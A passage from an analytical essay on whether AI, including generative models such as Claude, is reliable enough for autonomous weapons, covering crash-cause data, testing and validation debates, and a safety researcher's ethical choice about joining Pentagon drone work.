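| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it | Firing at a tank that isn't there |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into its path | Attacking a civilian who runs towards it for help |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate | Overlooking a family beside the target |
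| Planning mistake | 7% | The car misjudges how a bicycle will move | Attacking the right truck as it passes a school |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, which caused 17% of the crashes. They discovered the other problems after the cars were on real roads. This is good evidence against relying on simulation alone, because programmers can simulate only the hazards they think of. The figures are shares of crashes, though, so they don't show how often the cars crash or whether they are safer than human drivers.

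A self-driving car from Cruise once struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, because it had no sensors underneath and its software had lost track of her. A human driver would probably have guessed where she was. A weapon has a similar problem when a person it has been tracking disappears behind a wall and someone else comes out.

Cummings considers generative AI, the kind that includes Claude, "highly unsuitable" for weapons, so she supports Anthropic's judgement of its own product. Some of her evidence is old. She cites tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and her figure of 53% for the best accuracy in spatial reasoning comes from a paper on text-to-image programs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so excluding current ones on these grounds would require new tests. Her point that such models can give different answers to the same input does not depend on those scores.

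She nevertheless thinks a ban on AI in weapons is impractical, because the same technology runs household devices and plans airliners' routes. That reason is not convincing on its own, because a treaty can ban one use of a technology and allow others. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, still lets factories use chemicals that could also be made into weapons. Her stronger reason is that some countries would not join a treaty, just as some have not joined the ban on landmines.

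Cummings wants physical test ranges for AI instead of a ban, and she wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to work together on specific testing protocols. She hopes these will fill the gap left by the American cuts to testing staff. Airlines and manufacturers solved many problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, but self-driving companies don't share theirs. Armies will be even more reluctant to share, because an enemy could learn how to defeat a weapon from a report on how it fails. They could share test methods more easily than results, and a country with a ready-made range and protocol could finish its own tests sooner.

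The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, says there is currently no evidence that anyone can validate AI systems to the standard that safety-critical uses require. It therefore supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until such evidence exists.

Safety engineers judge a system against a threshold set for a particular use. A company that builds one model for millions of customers has no particular use or threshold to judge it against. The AI Now Institute argues that existing evaluations of such models have little relevance to safety-critical work, and that the people who profit from AI have been allowed to choose their own thresholds. Corporate secrecy and military classification prevent outsiders from checking the results.

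This criticism applies to Anthropic too. Amodei said the company was "a good judge" of what its models can do reliably. His warning is credible because it cost Anthropic business, but the same company might later declare a model reliable enough when a large contract is at stake. An outside body with its own threshold would be more trustworthy in both cases.

Steckler and the AI Now Institute could both be right, because a lack of evidence that models can meet the standard doesn't prove that they never will. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime. A moratorium on use could still let engineers build prototypes and test them on closed ranges, which would be necessary to collect the evidence that would end the moratorium.

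The Pentagon may not be able to produce such evidence itself. According to the California court, the department and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, partly by comparing its answers with people's. But War on the Rocks reports that the department depends on its suppliers' benchmarks, and that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate these models on the scale the department needs. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures predate the Iran war, and the gap may have changed since.

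### A researcher's choice

Suppose the Pentagon asks a safety researcher to make an autonomous drone less likely to attack civilians. One reason to accept is that the Pentagon may field the drone anyway, since other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. If it does, making the drone safer should save lives. The researcher might also find a fault serious enough to stop the project. And if Amodei is right that the country may eventually need such weapons to keep up with its adversaries, someone careful should work on them.

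However, the researcher will have little say in how the Pentagon uses the work. Anthropic had a valuable product and still could not get the department to accept two limits. A safety improvement may also persuade officials to field a drone they would otherwise have rejected, which can increase total harm, as in the earlier model. Success would remove the objection about reliability, but Amodei's question about who can say no would remain unanswered.

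The case for refusing is partly practical. A shortage of skilled engineers already delays Pentagon AI projects, so a refusal might give Congress time to write rules. A well-known researcher who takes part also lends the weapon credibility, even if the safety work achieves little. Consequences matter less to people who object in principle, because if it is wrong to help a machine decide whom to kill, it is still wrong when someone else would have done it.

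The usual reply is that a less careful person will take the job. But being replaceable also reduces the good the researcher can do by accepting. If there is a 90% chance that an equally good replacement would take the job, there is only a 10% chance that refusing would stop the work, or that accepting would give civilians protection they would otherwise lack. Replaceability is a good reason to take part only for someone who would do the work better than the replacement or insist on conditions the replacement would not.

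The type of work also matters. Software that recognises targets more accurately mainly removes an obstacle to fielding. A test that measures how often the drone mistakes civilians for soldiers could lead officials to approve the drone or stop it, depending on the result. A mechanism that lets an operator call off an attack gives people more control, but it may also make officials more willing to approve the drone.

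Before accepting, the researcher could ask the Pentagon to write down the error rate at which it would reject the drone, and to let someone outside the program see the test results. Secrecy rules might limit outside access, but officials could still set a threshold. If they won't name a result that would make them reject the drone, the tests are unlikely to affect their decision.
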